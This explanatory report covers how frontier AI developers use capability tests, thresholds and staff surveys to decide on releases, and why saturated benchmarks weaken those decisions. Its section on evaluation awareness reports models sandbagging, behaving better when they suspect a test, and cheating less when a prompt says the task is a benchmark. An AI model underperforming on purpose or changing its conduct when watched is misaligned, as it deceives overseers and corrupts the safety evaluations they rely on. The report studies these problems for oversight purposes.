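# How oversight of frontier AI works when capability benchmarks are unreliable

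## How test results came to decide whether a model may be released

Oversight of frontier AI means deciding whether the most capable general-purpose AI models are safe enough to train, release and finance. Companies that train these models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. Their models write software, answer research questions in biology and carry out long tasks on a computer, and someone could use the same abilities to make a weapon or break into a network. From 2023 onwards, developers dealt with this danger largely by testing each new model on tasks that stood in for the dangerous ability. If the model did poorly on them, developers took that as grounds for release.

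In early 2025, *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, an article on the news site Transformer, described the reasoning as simple: if a model cannot do dangerous things, it must be safe to release. Many of the tests were benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare models. Lawrence Chan of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Transformer that the companies were implicitly relying on low benchmark scores. The assumption was that a model that does badly on a biology quiz will hardly help anyone make a bioweapon.

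### Thresholds and frameworks

Before a company can test a model for a dangerous ability, it has to specify the ability and the level it is testing for. A capability threshold is a level of ability, defined in advance, at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. The running example here is a threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which a model reaches once it can do the whole job of an entry-level researcher at the company who works only remotely. A model that could do this work might speed up AI development so much that existing ways of assessing risk could not keep pace, and Anthropic also treats the ability as an early warning of wider autonomy. For a model at the threshold, the policy requires security strong enough to stop criminals and most other attackers from stealing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The company must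 also argue in writing that it has reduced to an acceptable level the risk that the model will pursue goals of its own.

Other developers define their thresholds differently. In version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, Google DeepMind based its first threshold for automated AI research on results. The model must have "been used to accelerate AI development", and progress must have sped up substantially compared with historical rates. Read literally, this definition can't be checked until people have used the model, whereas Anthropic's at least lends itself to testing task by task.

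Developers publish safety frameworks that set out their thresholds, tests and safeguards, and who decides. Many companies already had general risk policies. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the frameworks add scrutiny of the most severe risks, including risks from abilities that no model yet has. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies each promised to write a framework, and four more joined them later.

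*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counted twelve developers that had published a framework as of September 2026: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine leading companies, urged four of them (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral) to publish a full framework. Developers also keep revising their frameworks. Anthropic is on version 3.4, in force since July 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August after a model came near a critical threshold for cyberattacks.

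METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks as they stood in December 2025 and counts how many contained each of nine elements.

| Element | What it covers | Frameworks, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that would pose severe risk | 9 |
| Weight security | Protection of the model against theft | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Limits on access and misuse | 12 |
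| Conditions for halting release | When the company will not deploy | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When the company will stop training | 8 |
| Full elicitation | Tests that do not underestimate the model | 7 |
| Timing of tests | When and how often testing takes place | 9 |
| Accountability | Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| Updates | How the company revises the policy | 12 |

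Most of the frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on cyberattacks and on advanced autonomous behaviour, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%.

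### The decision rule

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in May 2025, sets out the steps from threshold to release. The company first decides whether a new model needs full testing, which is required if the model is notably more capable than the last one that was fully tested. That means either a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. A model that meets neither condition needs no further tests.

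Full testing has four parts. The company must identify the most likely and most consequential ways the ability could lead to harm, and argue that it has not missed any that carry substantial risk. It must run tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills. It must try hard to get good performance out of the model (known as elicitation), using versions without safety training because a refusal can look like an inability. Finally, it must informally forecast how much the results will improve before the next round.

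Staff then report the findings, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the case is good enough. If it is, the company releases the model with the ordinary safeguards of the time: training to refuse harmful requests, automated detection of misuse, and security against opportunistic thieves. If it is not, the company treats the model as though it had crossed the threshold. The rule is appealing largely because this default puts the burden of proof on the developer, so that an inconclusive test leads to more protection.

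The argument that carries the decision is a rule-out, an argument from evidence that a model is below a capability threshold. For the entry-level researcher it runs as follows:

1. A model that could do the whole job would also pass this test.
2. The model failed the test, although the testers did what they could to bring out its full ability.
3. So the model cannot do the job, and it is below the threshold.
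4. A model below every threshold is safe enough with ordinary safeguards.
5. So the company may release it with ordinary safeguards.

As a shortcut for the first premise, Anthropic chose a checkpoint easier than the researcher threshold. The checkpoint was a wide range of software tasks that would take a skilled person two to eight hours. Anthropic reasoned that a model that had not reached the checkpoint could not have reached the threshold either.

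The rule always left some room for judgement, even while the tests still gave clear results. The first version, from 2023, relied on tests that Anthropic specified in advance. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced them with the broader written case, saying that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. It also dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer between current models and the threshold, conceding that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be.

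### What the tests are

Four kinds of test supply most of the evidence. Question sets give the model written problems, often in biology or chemistry, and a program marks the answers. They are quick and cheap to run, but they measure knowledge more than practical skill. Agent tasks give the model tools and a goal, such as fixing a bug in real software, and check whether the result works. In expert red-teaming, specialists manually try to get dangerous help from the model. Uplift studies compare how well people do a task with and without the model. For example, novices might attempt a harmless imitation of the steps in a weapons project, with only some of them given access to the model.

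The slower methods, which need people, generally give better evidence about real harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) suggests starting with the least demanding tests. A developer can first check whether the new model is weaker than one already judged safe. If it is not, the developer tests for particular skills that experts regard as bottlenecks, such as wet-lab work. The developer simulates a large part of the threat from end to end only if no bottleneck remains. The Forum adds that in practice developers often mix the stages or run them in parallel.

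Anthropic applied this rule to the researcher threshold when it assessed Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. The model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a release, describes two tests for the two-to-eight-hour checkpoint. In the first, the model solved an average of 16.6 out of 42 hard programming problems, below the bar of 50%. The second asked for an efficient program to remove near-duplicate lines from a file, and the bar was success in 20% of attempts. The model succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts, about a third. Although it had failed most attempts, it had passed the bar, so Anthropic declared the test saturated and no longer valid for a rule-out.

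Opus 4 still mostly fell short on the harder tests. It scored 0.355 on a suite of scaled-down research projects. Anthropic had committed in advance to a bar of 0.6 and was confident that a model scoring below it could not replace an entry-level researcher. On a task to write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, Opus 4 passed 64% of the basic checks and 9% of the advanced ones, where the bar was 90%. It cleared the bar in one run of a task on teaching a simulated four-legged robot to move. Anthropic also asked four of its researchers, each of whom had spent more than two hours trying the model on their own work, whether it could completely automate a junior colleague's job. All four said no, and the company concluded that the model was below the threshold.

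Four people is a small sample, but in 2025 their answer only had to agree with a set of test scores. By February 2026 most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were saturated, and the company based the same conclusion about a later model mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In July 2026, under a revised threshold, Anthropic again judged that a new model, Claude Opus 5, was "not close to substituting" for its research staff.

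### Why "cannot" is harder to show than "can"

One success is enough to show that a model can do something. Ruling out a capability requires an upper bound on the model's ability, which is a claim about every method a capable user might try, including methods nobody has thought of yet.

Even results from a simple question set can be hard to interpret. Opus 4 averaged 0.45 on a set of unusual biology problems, but scored 0.81 when Anthropic took the best of 30 attempts at each question. The company used the average because it reasoned that an attacker couldn't tell which of the 30 answers was right. That seems fair, but it is an assumption about attackers rather than a measurement of the model, and the gap between the two scores shows how much such assumptions can affect the result.

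Elicitation raises a similar doubt. Opus 4 scored 0.355 on the suite of research projects, lower than the 0.440 scored by Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older and generally weaker model. Anthropic suspected this was partly because its staff had tuned the prompts for the older model. If so, Opus 4's score partly reflects the test set-up. This hardly mattered with the bar at 0.6, but it could have decided the outcome for a model scoring 0.55. The second premise of every rule-out depends on full elicitation, yet only seven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include a commitment to it.

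The bound must also hold after release, when users find better prompts and build better tools around the model, and anyone who stole the weights could retrain it. Anthropic required some safety margin for this in its 2025 policy but acknowledged that such effects are very hard to estimate.

The first premise makes a test informative only when a model fails it. A model that cannot do most of a junior researcher's typical tasks cannot do the job, but one that can do them may still be unable to do the job, because the test leaves out a good deal of it. So when a model passes, the developer loses its argument that the model is safe but gains little evidence that it is dangerous.

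In May 2025, Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold of giving significant help to people with basic technical training in making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the statement, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude 4 You*, the company said that "clearly ruling out" the risk was no longer possible, although it had been possible for every earlier model. Anthropic released the model with the stronger safeguards as a precaution. The default worked as designed in this case, partly because the stronger safeguards were ready.

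### Who has to decide

Company leaders and boards most directly face the decisions about whether to keep training a model, whether to release it and to whom, and which safeguards it needs. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, two executives make the release decision, then share it and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, before going ahead. The board must approve changes to the policy itself. Authority is less clear at Google DeepMind, where the Future of Life Institute could not establish which body, if any, can halt a release independently of the executives.

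Regulators have to decide whether to believe a developer's account of its models, whether the developer has kept to its framework, and whether to intervene against a particular model. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the threshold for a large developer as annual revenue above $500 million. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. To check that a model has not reached a tier, officials need an upper bound on its abilities, just as the company does. Officials can also intervene without such a bound. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 suspended within days of its public release, citing national security.

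An order like the one against Fable 5 immediately takes a product off the market. Investors deciding whether to finance a developer, and at what price, therefore have to judge both how dangerous a model is and whether the company can persuade a government that it is safe.

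## Why benchmark scores stopped ruling out dangerous abilities

A failed test is evidence of safety only if a dangerous model would have been more likely to pass it. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much more likely it has to be. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is dangerous, meaning that the model has crossed some capability threshold. The company runs a test that a dangerous model would pass 95% of the time and a safe model 20% of the time. (All the figures in this example are invented.) If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous becomes

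(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.80) = 0.7%

If the model passes, the same calculation with the pass rates gives 35%. The test separates the two cases well, so the company learns a lot from either result, and a failure is reasonably good grounds for ruling out the ability.

Now suppose that models have improved, and that safe and dangerous ones alike pass the test 99% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the model is dangerous is

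(0.10 × 0.99) / (0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.99) = 10%

Saturation makes the two pass rates cancel, so the company is left with the 10% it started from. Contamination, weak elicitation, evaluation awareness and unrealistically tidy tasks weaken a rule-out by shifting one of the two pass rates, some much more than others.

### Saturation

Hard benchmarks now saturate quickly. Tier 4 is the most difficult part of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* by the technology outlet QbitAI. Epoch declared the tier saturated.

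*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text benchmarks from developers' reports and the research literature to find out how common saturation is and what slows it. The paper calls a benchmark saturated when its best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and are nearing the highest level that seems attainable. Its saturation index uses the gap between the scores of the best and fifth-best models. Dividing this gap by its standard error (roughly, the difference that chance alone would produce) gives a number R, and the index is exp(−R²). The index equals 1 when the models tie and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. On a benchmark of 400 questions, scores of 95% and 91% give an index of 0.78, while 95% and 75% give 0.03. With the threshold set at 0.7, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated.

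The "nearly half" figure is less certain than it looks because it depends on how questions are counted. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating, the researchers replaced the number of questions with its square root, so 400 questions count as 20. If all 400 count, the gap between 95% and 91% is well beyond chance and the index drops below 0.01. When the researchers counted every question across their whole sample, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five bands. Most moved to a neighbouring band, and the ranking of benchmarks from least to most saturated hardly changed. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks resist saturation than about how many are already saturated.

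Age and size predicted saturation most consistently. Among benchmarks released in the previous two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though this trend was not statistically significant by itself. Larger benchmarks were less prone to saturation, but this is partly because the saturation index includes size in its formula. Keeping the questions private made no measurable difference, though the sample included few private benchmarks. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were no less prone to saturation than multiple-choice ones. Multilingual benchmarks seemed to last longer, but they were also newer. Having experts write or select the questions was the only design choice that seemed to help.

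Saturation makes the strongest models look less capable than they are, because a score can't rise past the top of the scale. But a benchmark can stop supporting a rule-out long before scores reach the top. Anthropic's duplicate-removal test stopped supporting one while Claude Opus 4 was still failing most attempts. A benchmark can also be saturated according to the index and still support a rule-out. If the five best models all scored 10%, the index would be 1, but a company could still use the benchmark for a rule-out if a dangerous model would score 80%. Akhtar and colleagues call such a low plateau stagnation, and their index does not distinguish it from true saturation.

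### What an almost-solved test can measure

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, shows what happens to an upper bound as a set of tasks runs out. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results, a procedure set out in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If a task takes a person t hours and the model's horizon is h hours, the predicted chance of success is

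p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart in February 2026, with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an upper 95% bound of about 60 hours. The model succeeded at more than 80% of the suite and could reliably do all but a dozen or so tasks, which left few failures for estimating the task length at which it fails half the time.

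If b is 0.8, for example, a model with a 12-hour horizon should succeed at 88% of one-hour tasks and a model with a 60-hour horizon at 96%, so short tasks do little to tell the two apart. At 16 hours the rates are 44% and 74%, but in a suite with ten such tasks that difference is only about three successes, which could be due to luck. METR calculates the interval by redrawing the tasks at random many times, and whenever a draw leaves out a few of the failures, the estimated horizon jumps. The estimate can't fall as far, because the model has many successes on shorter tasks.

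A company could not have used this result to show that Opus 4.6 was unable to do a 40-hour task, even though the central estimate was less than a third as long. Adding more long tasks helps temporarily. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and doubled the number that take at least eight hours, to 31. For the previous model, Opus 4.5, this cut the upper bound from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. The ratio rose again to about five for Opus 4.6, which arrived three weeks later. METR had also measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks, so the scale is least certain for the long tasks that matter most.

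Choices in the analysis add to the uncertainty. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older ones less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis treating the human times as uncertain. A systematic error in those times as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower a horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every variation. The scale is also uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used the same 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI models. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

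From May 2026, METR's time-horizon chart carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the latest update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It includes much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

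### Contamination and weak elicitation

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions, or close variants of them, are in a model's training data. Contamination makes the model look more capable than it is, because it can recall answers instead of working them out. OpenAI found signs of contamination in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software bugs. According to Akhtar and colleagues, scores on it increasingly reflected how much of the underlying code a model had seen in training. Some of the benchmark's automatic checks also rejected correct solutions, which lowered scores.

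Developers can inflate a score without any leak by training on similar tasks. *How to game the METR plot* applies this to the time horizon. At the time, only 14 tasks were in the range of lengths that determined the leading models' horizons, and most were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning exercises. Developers already train models heavily for such work, and one or two more successes would have raised a model's horizon considerably.

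In the Bayes example, contamination mainly raises the pass rate of safe models. If that rate rises from 20% to 60%, the chance that a passing model is dangerous falls from 35% to 15%, so a pass is a weaker warning. A model that fails still has only a 1.4% chance of being dangerous, because a model that fails even with help from memory is probably weak. Failing the test can therefore still rule out dangerous abilities, although fewer safe models will fail it.

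Weak elicitation, by contrast, makes a model look less capable than it is. Poor prompts, missing tools or too small a computing budget can all cause this, and it directly weakens the case for ruling out a dangerous ability. If a dangerous model passes only 50% of the time because of poor testing, a model that fails still has a 6.5% chance of being dangerous, about nine times the figure for the well-run test.

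Outsiders can sometimes draw far more ability out of a model with a few weeks of work. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that his company's AI agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with additional training and human expertise. To avoid underestimating a model, METR chooses the model's tools on a separate set of practice tasks and checks whether the model had a large enough budget. The evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. A careful tester on that schedule could still miss an ability that a specialist team would bring out in a month.

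### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test is harder for testers to deal with than a bad prompt, which they can fix. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, voiced or not, that it may be in a test. O’Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes two ways a model might act on this recognition. It might sandbag, which means deliberately underperforming on a test of ability, and so look less capable than it is. Or it might behave better than usual on a test of conduct, and so look safer than it is.

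In some tests, models now routinely recognise that they may be under evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the model considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of conduct) in 96% of cases. This figure does not measure how often the results were wrong, because a model can consider the possibility and still behave as it would have anyway.

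Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to check whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. A second model judged that it had in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 32% of those for Opus 5, an earlier model. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little indication of which way the choices went or how much difference they made. Without that information, a reader can't correct the audit's results for the effect of test awareness.

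A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut that amounted to cheating. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, and in 7% with one line at the top of the prompt stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% without it and 53% with it). The experiment took a few days and used a single task, chosen because it had shown the clearest change before, and peralice calls the result very tentative. Unlike the larger figures, though, it compares the same model with and without the cue.

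The evidence here shows that models change their conduct, for example by cheating less when they think someone is watching. It doesn't show that they hide skills, which is what matters when ruling out a dangerous ability. If a dangerous model did sandbag, it would affect the Bayes example in the same way as weak elicitation, except that more effort from the testers might not help. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, expects the problem to become harder to detect as models get better at concealing what they have recognised.

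More realistic tests are a partial remedy. AISI extended Petri, the standard open-source tool, to simulate a coding agent at work inside an AI company. Models mentioned that they might be in a test substantially less often in this simulation than in Petri itself. The later result for Mythos 5.2 makes it doubtful that greater realism can keep models from suspecting a test for long.

### Tidy tasks and real work

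Most benchmark tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have an answer that a program can check. Real work depends on earlier conversations, familiarity with a project and other people, and often nobody can tell right away whether the result is good. A high benchmark score therefore tends to make a model look more capable of a job than it is. METR suggests reading a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer with little or no background could do in two hours. It also found that models do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it. OpenAI has reported a similar gap between tasks its employees assign and the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America.

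This bias is fairly harmless for ruling out a dangerous ability as long as models fail the test. Once they pass, it is unclear whether they can also do the parts of the job that the test left out. Cybersecurity has reached this point. Slater told Axios that current tests cover "the most bare bones fundamentals of capabilities", and that the field is very far from measuring whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment. Earlier cyber benchmarks consisted of isolated puzzles. A real attacker has to move through a defended network, and a model might do this worse than its puzzle scores suggest, or better if it can retry easily and use whatever passwords it finds.

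### Why replacements come slowly

When a test wears out, the natural response is to write a harder one. For tests that use human working time as their scale, the cost grows with the ability of the models. Suppose METR wanted fifty new tasks of 32 hours each, with two people timed on each:

50 tasks × 2 people × 32 hours = 3,200 hours

That is more than a year and a half of full-time work for one specialist, and the timing alone could easily cost over a million dollars. These figures exclude writing and checking the tasks, as well as failed attempts, since METR averages only the successful ones. Hiring more people shortens the wait, but each attempt still takes four working days, and the people must be skilled enough to finish.

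Meanwhile, if models' horizons double every 3.6 months, the best model's horizon will reach a suite's longest tasks in about seven months when those tasks start at four times its length. The upper bound will be too loose to be useful well before then. Fifty 32-hour tasks would have been a generous extension when Opus 4.6 appeared in February 2026, but by November the leading models were finishing tasks of about 40 hours.

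Question sets are easier to extend, but they too become less useful as models improve. Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert questions, came out in early 2025 as a successor to an older test that models had nearly maxed out. The best score has since risen from 13.4% to 44.7%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Models can still score higher, but results on academic questions are weak evidence of whether someone could use a model to cause harm.

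### Harder tests, open problems and real work

Testers can still learn something about a frontier model by setting harder tasks, posing unsolved problems, or giving it real work. How far these tests can rule out dangerous abilities depends on how a dangerous model and a safe one would each perform on them.

Harder tests can still rule out dangerous abilities, but only for a short time. METR's longer tasks made it possible to measure the best models again in November, and expert-written benchmarks have stayed useful longer than most. A developer still has to rule out these abilities again for each new model, and it may not yet have tasks hard enough to do so.

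A model cannot have memorised the answer to an unsolved problem. This advantage lasts only until someone publishes a solution, though testers can compare models fairly by giving several of them the same new problem at once. But such problems may be too hard, since a model can help somebody break into a network without being able to settle an open question in mathematics. A test that nearly every model fails is almost as useless for ruling out danger as one that nearly every model passes. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that a dangerous model would solve a given problem 5% of the time and a safe one 1%. Success would be a useful warning, because it would raise the chance of danger to 36%, but failure would lower it only to 9.6%.

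Tests on real work come closest to the evidence needed to rule out a dangerous ability, because the task can be part of the job named in the threshold. For the November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which is part of an AI researcher's job. Newsroom America, summarizing an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's staff considered none of the results useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. These failures count more directly than any coding benchmark score against the claim that current models could replace a researcher.

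METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations. Models a year earlier had been clearly below it. No program can mark this kind of work, so METR's own researchers have to read each design and judge whether it is any good. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

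## How expert judgement fills the gap

When a test no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones, a developer can use expert elicitation, a procedure for collecting and combining judgements from people with relevant knowledge. Risk analysts have long used formal versions of it for questions that experiments can't settle, such as how likely a volcano is to erupt, but frontier developers have mostly used informal versions. The best-documented example is the staff survey behind Anthropic's judgement that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher.

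### The survey of 16 staff

In February 2026, Opus 4.6 scored 0.612 on the suite of scaled-down research projects, just above the bar that Opus 4 had missed by a wide margin nine months earlier. It still fell short on a few tests, including the compiler task, where it passed 66% of the advanced checks. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model acknowledges that the automated tests no longer gave useful evidence for a rule-out.

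Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools, keep notes and work for long periods). Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of its models, whose work may be unusually easy to automate, so Anthropic also included people from general research channels and infrastructure roles. It acknowledged the drawback that people need a lot of experience with a model to have an informed opinion of it.

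The first answers were as follows.

| Could the model replace an entry-level researcher? | Staff |
|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months (below 50%) | 11 |
| Likely within three months, with improvements | 3 |
| Already possible with existing tools | 2 |

Five of the 16 respondents initially put the model at the threshold or within three months of it. Several of the five had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with this one. Some doubted that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help, and some reported very small gains in their own productivity. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. The system card gives the final result as 0 of 16. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) repeats that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, leaves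 out the original split, and rates the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low.

The written comments were more mixed than the final count. Staff said the model lacked taste, struggled to revise its plans and lost track of large codebases, but several thought it had enough "raw power" for the job and was limited by missing context and tools. These comments make a rule-out harder to support, because to answer the survey well, respondents had to guess what the model could do with better tools that did not yet exist. In a test of code optimisation, an experimental scaffold raised the model's best speed-up to 427-fold, from 190-fold with Anthropic's standard scaffold. Anthropic equates a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours of expert work.

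Anthropic described its case that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold as more tenuous than for any previous model, and thought a model could well cross it in the near future. It therefore prepared the written argument about misaligned goals that its policy required for models that crossed the threshold. The security required for such models was already in place, so wrongly concluding that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold would have affected its safeguards less than usual.

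### METR's objections

On 8 May 2026, METR published two versions of a review of the Risk Report's section on automated research. The original covers the section as METR received it, and the updated version takes into account corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. In both, METR agrees that the risk was very low but finds Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show this.

METR objected most strongly to the lowest answer on the form, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 45% would have ticked the same box. Anthropic had used these answers to support a claim of very low risk, but the options were too coarse to show that the risk was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) also questions whether staff can make well-calibrated judgements about AI's effect on their work,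 particularly about what a model they had hardly used could do at its best.

METR considered the survey's framing a smaller problem. The form's title named the tier of safeguards at stake, and its opening line described the survey to staff as one of the main inputs to the decision. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this wording might lead people to understate what the model could do. It also considered the sample of 16 a minor weakness.

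The follow-ups could also have biased the result, because people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. METR saw only summaries of these conversations but found no sign of strong pressure. Even if every conversation was fair, contacting only the people who gave high answers could bias the result. If a fifth of the respondents had misunderstood the question, whichever answer they gave, that would be one of the five high answers and about two of the eleven low ones. By contacting only the five, Anthropic could have corrected the first mistake but not the other two, so the number of high answers could only fall.

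One of the five never answered the question directly, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a no. METR classed this as a significant issue in its original review, and suggested reporting that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after follow-up and that one had not directly answered. METR dropped the objection in its updated review, assuming that Anthropic would correct the wording.

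METR's other objections would apply even to a flawless survey. Anthropic asked about full replacement, but AI could greatly speed up research without it. A model might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people only chose the direction. Anthropic also used AI research as an early proxy for automated research in other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument, ideally with evidence comparing how soon models could automate work in each field.

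METR accepted the conclusion largely because of other evidence. Its own evaluations indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do the research, and months of public use had produced no credible report of the model substantially automating a dangerous scientific field. Anthropic also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it, which METR found helpful but insufficient. The record of public use came after the release, so it could not have informed that decision. It makes Anthropic's conclusion more credible but does not show that the survey was a sound basis for it.

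### What sixteen answers can show

Suppose all 16 respondents put the chance of a drop-in replacement at 30%. Each would tick the lowest box, and the company would report that 0 of 16 believed the model met the threshold. It would report the same result if their average estimate were 1% or 49%. METR recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely", defined as below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

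Better options would still leave the problem that colleagues tend to be wrong together. Anthropic's staff use the same model with the same tools, hear the same internal discussions and read the same survey wording. If r is the correlation between any two respondents' errors, the average of n estimates carries as much information as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For 16 people and a correlation of 0.5, the result is

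16 / (1 + 15 × 0.5) = 1.9

With a correlation of 0.5, the 16 answers are worth about two independent answers. That correlation is only an illustration, since nobody has measured it for this group. If it were 0.2, the answers would be worth four. At 0.5, asking 100 staff would barely help, because the figure cannot exceed two however many people take part. The larger sample METR recommends would protect Anthropic against happening to pick 16 unusual people, but not against a mistake that most of the company shares.

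A company must also decide how many high answers are too many. For Opus 4.5, the previous model, Anthropic decided in advance that it would consider the threshold ruled out if most of the staff surveyed thought the model could not automate a junior researcher's job and most thought it made them less than three times as productive. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that a model could satisfy this rule and still have a large chance of being over the threshold. He argued that if a quarter of the staff thought it could do the job, that would be strong evidence that it might. He still thought Opus 4.5 was very likely below the threshold, but he based this partly on METR's measurements and an assumption that it was not a big jump from earlier models.

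Opus 4.6 would have passed that rule even on the original answers. Eleven of the 16 said replacement was unlikely, and the median estimate of the productivity gain was 100%. Anthropic set no cut-off this time, saying only that it would broadly expect a model over the threshold to get many yes answers across most or all areas of its research.

Bayes' theorem shows how much a minority can matter. Suppose again that there is a 10% chance that the model has crossed the threshold, and that half the staff would say so if it had. If only 5% would wrongly say so about a model below the threshold, five high answers out of 16 raise the chance to about 90%:

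(0.10 × 0.5^16) / (0.10 × 0.5^16 + 0.90 × 0.05^5 × 0.95^11) = 0.91

If the question is confusing and 20% would wrongly say so, the same five answers lower it to 6%. Both figures are calculated as if the answers were independent, so they exaggerate how much the survey should change anyone's mind. But the meaning of five high answers still depends heavily on how often people misread the question. The follow-ups suggest that misreading was common. If so, Anthropic had good reason to rewrite the question and ask all 16 again, instead of revising only the answers that would have prevented a rule-out.

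In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release the model under the existing safeguards, but thought the system for making such decisions had broken down. He added that every other company's system was worse.

### From a survey to one official's judgement

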